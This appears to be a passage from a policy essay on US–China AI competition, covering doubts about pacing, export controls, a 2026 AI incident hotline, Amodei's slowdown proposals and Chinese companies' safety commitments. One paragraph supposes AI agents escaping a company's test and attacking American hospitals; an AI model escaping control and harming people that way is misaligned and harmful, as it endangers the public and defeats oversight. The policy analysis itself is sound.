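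Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Many worried about Chinese advantages that matter little in the short run. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

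Qian is right that "get ahead first" can become a permanent excuse. But the fear of losing the lead is only partly psychological, because the best open Chinese model is about three months behind on one index. On these figures, a short pause would be fairly safe, but a slowdown of several years would not.

Controls may also make China less willing to agree to anything. Sinha applies the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while its rival keeps racing. In that model, the rival stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about accidents might therefore slow China more than another restriction would. Yet Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's September essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

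### China and the incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step towards sharing such evidence. After a three-day summit in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The next session is due by November. China's State Council confirmed this the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

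VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* points out that neither the US nor the Chinese government explained what counts as an AI incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. Shortly before the summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an incident notification system to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, amid concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and failures of autonomous systems.

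The hotline could be very useful in an emergency. If agents escaped from a Chinese company's test and attacked American hospitals, Beijing could quickly explain that this was an accident and help stop them. But Beijing would first have to learn about the escape from the company, and American developers have sometimes taken weeks to disclose much smaller failures. The hotline also does not limit development. Amodei's plan for cooperation with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and a hotline falls short of even the lowest. Amodei nevertheless welcomed it in his November essay.

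At the summit, held less than two weeks after Amodei proposed a slowdown, China neither publicly accepted nor publicly rejected a limit on the pace of development. Xi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed with him. He later ruled out sharing American advances because the United States was so far ahead.

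Distrust could make it hard for China to accept an American proposal to slow down. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators were already arguing in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. Combining a joint slowdown with tighter export controls would probably strengthen that suspicion.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be open about what the models can do. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's list of published safety frameworks includes none from a Chinese company.
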